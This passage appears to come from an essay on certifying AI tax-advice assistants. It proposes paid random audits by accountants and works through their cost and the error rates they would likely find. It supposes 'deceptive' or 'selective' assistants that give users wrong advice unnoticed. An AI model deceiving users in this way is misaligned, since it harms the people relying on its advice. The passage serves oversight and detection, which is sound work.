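The crashes revealed that certification had failed, but nobody notices when the translator overpays her tax. A regulator could therefore certify deceptive assistants for ten years and have as clean a record as one who certified only honest ones.

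An institution could pay for checks that no single user can afford. Suppose it drew 500 home-office answers at random from those an assistant had already given to a million users, with their permission, and paid accountants £40 to check each one. This would cost £20,000, or 2 pence per user. If the assistant were selective and got 22% of such answers wrong, the accountants would find about 110 errors. If it were aligned and got 2% wrong, they would find about 10. Even if it made honest mistakes in 10% of its answers, they would find only about 50.

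Repeating these checks every year would produce something like an accident rate for the advice, which users could read without understanding tax law or AI. The checks would work only for questions an accountant can settle, so they would miss bad advice about a thirty-year pension.
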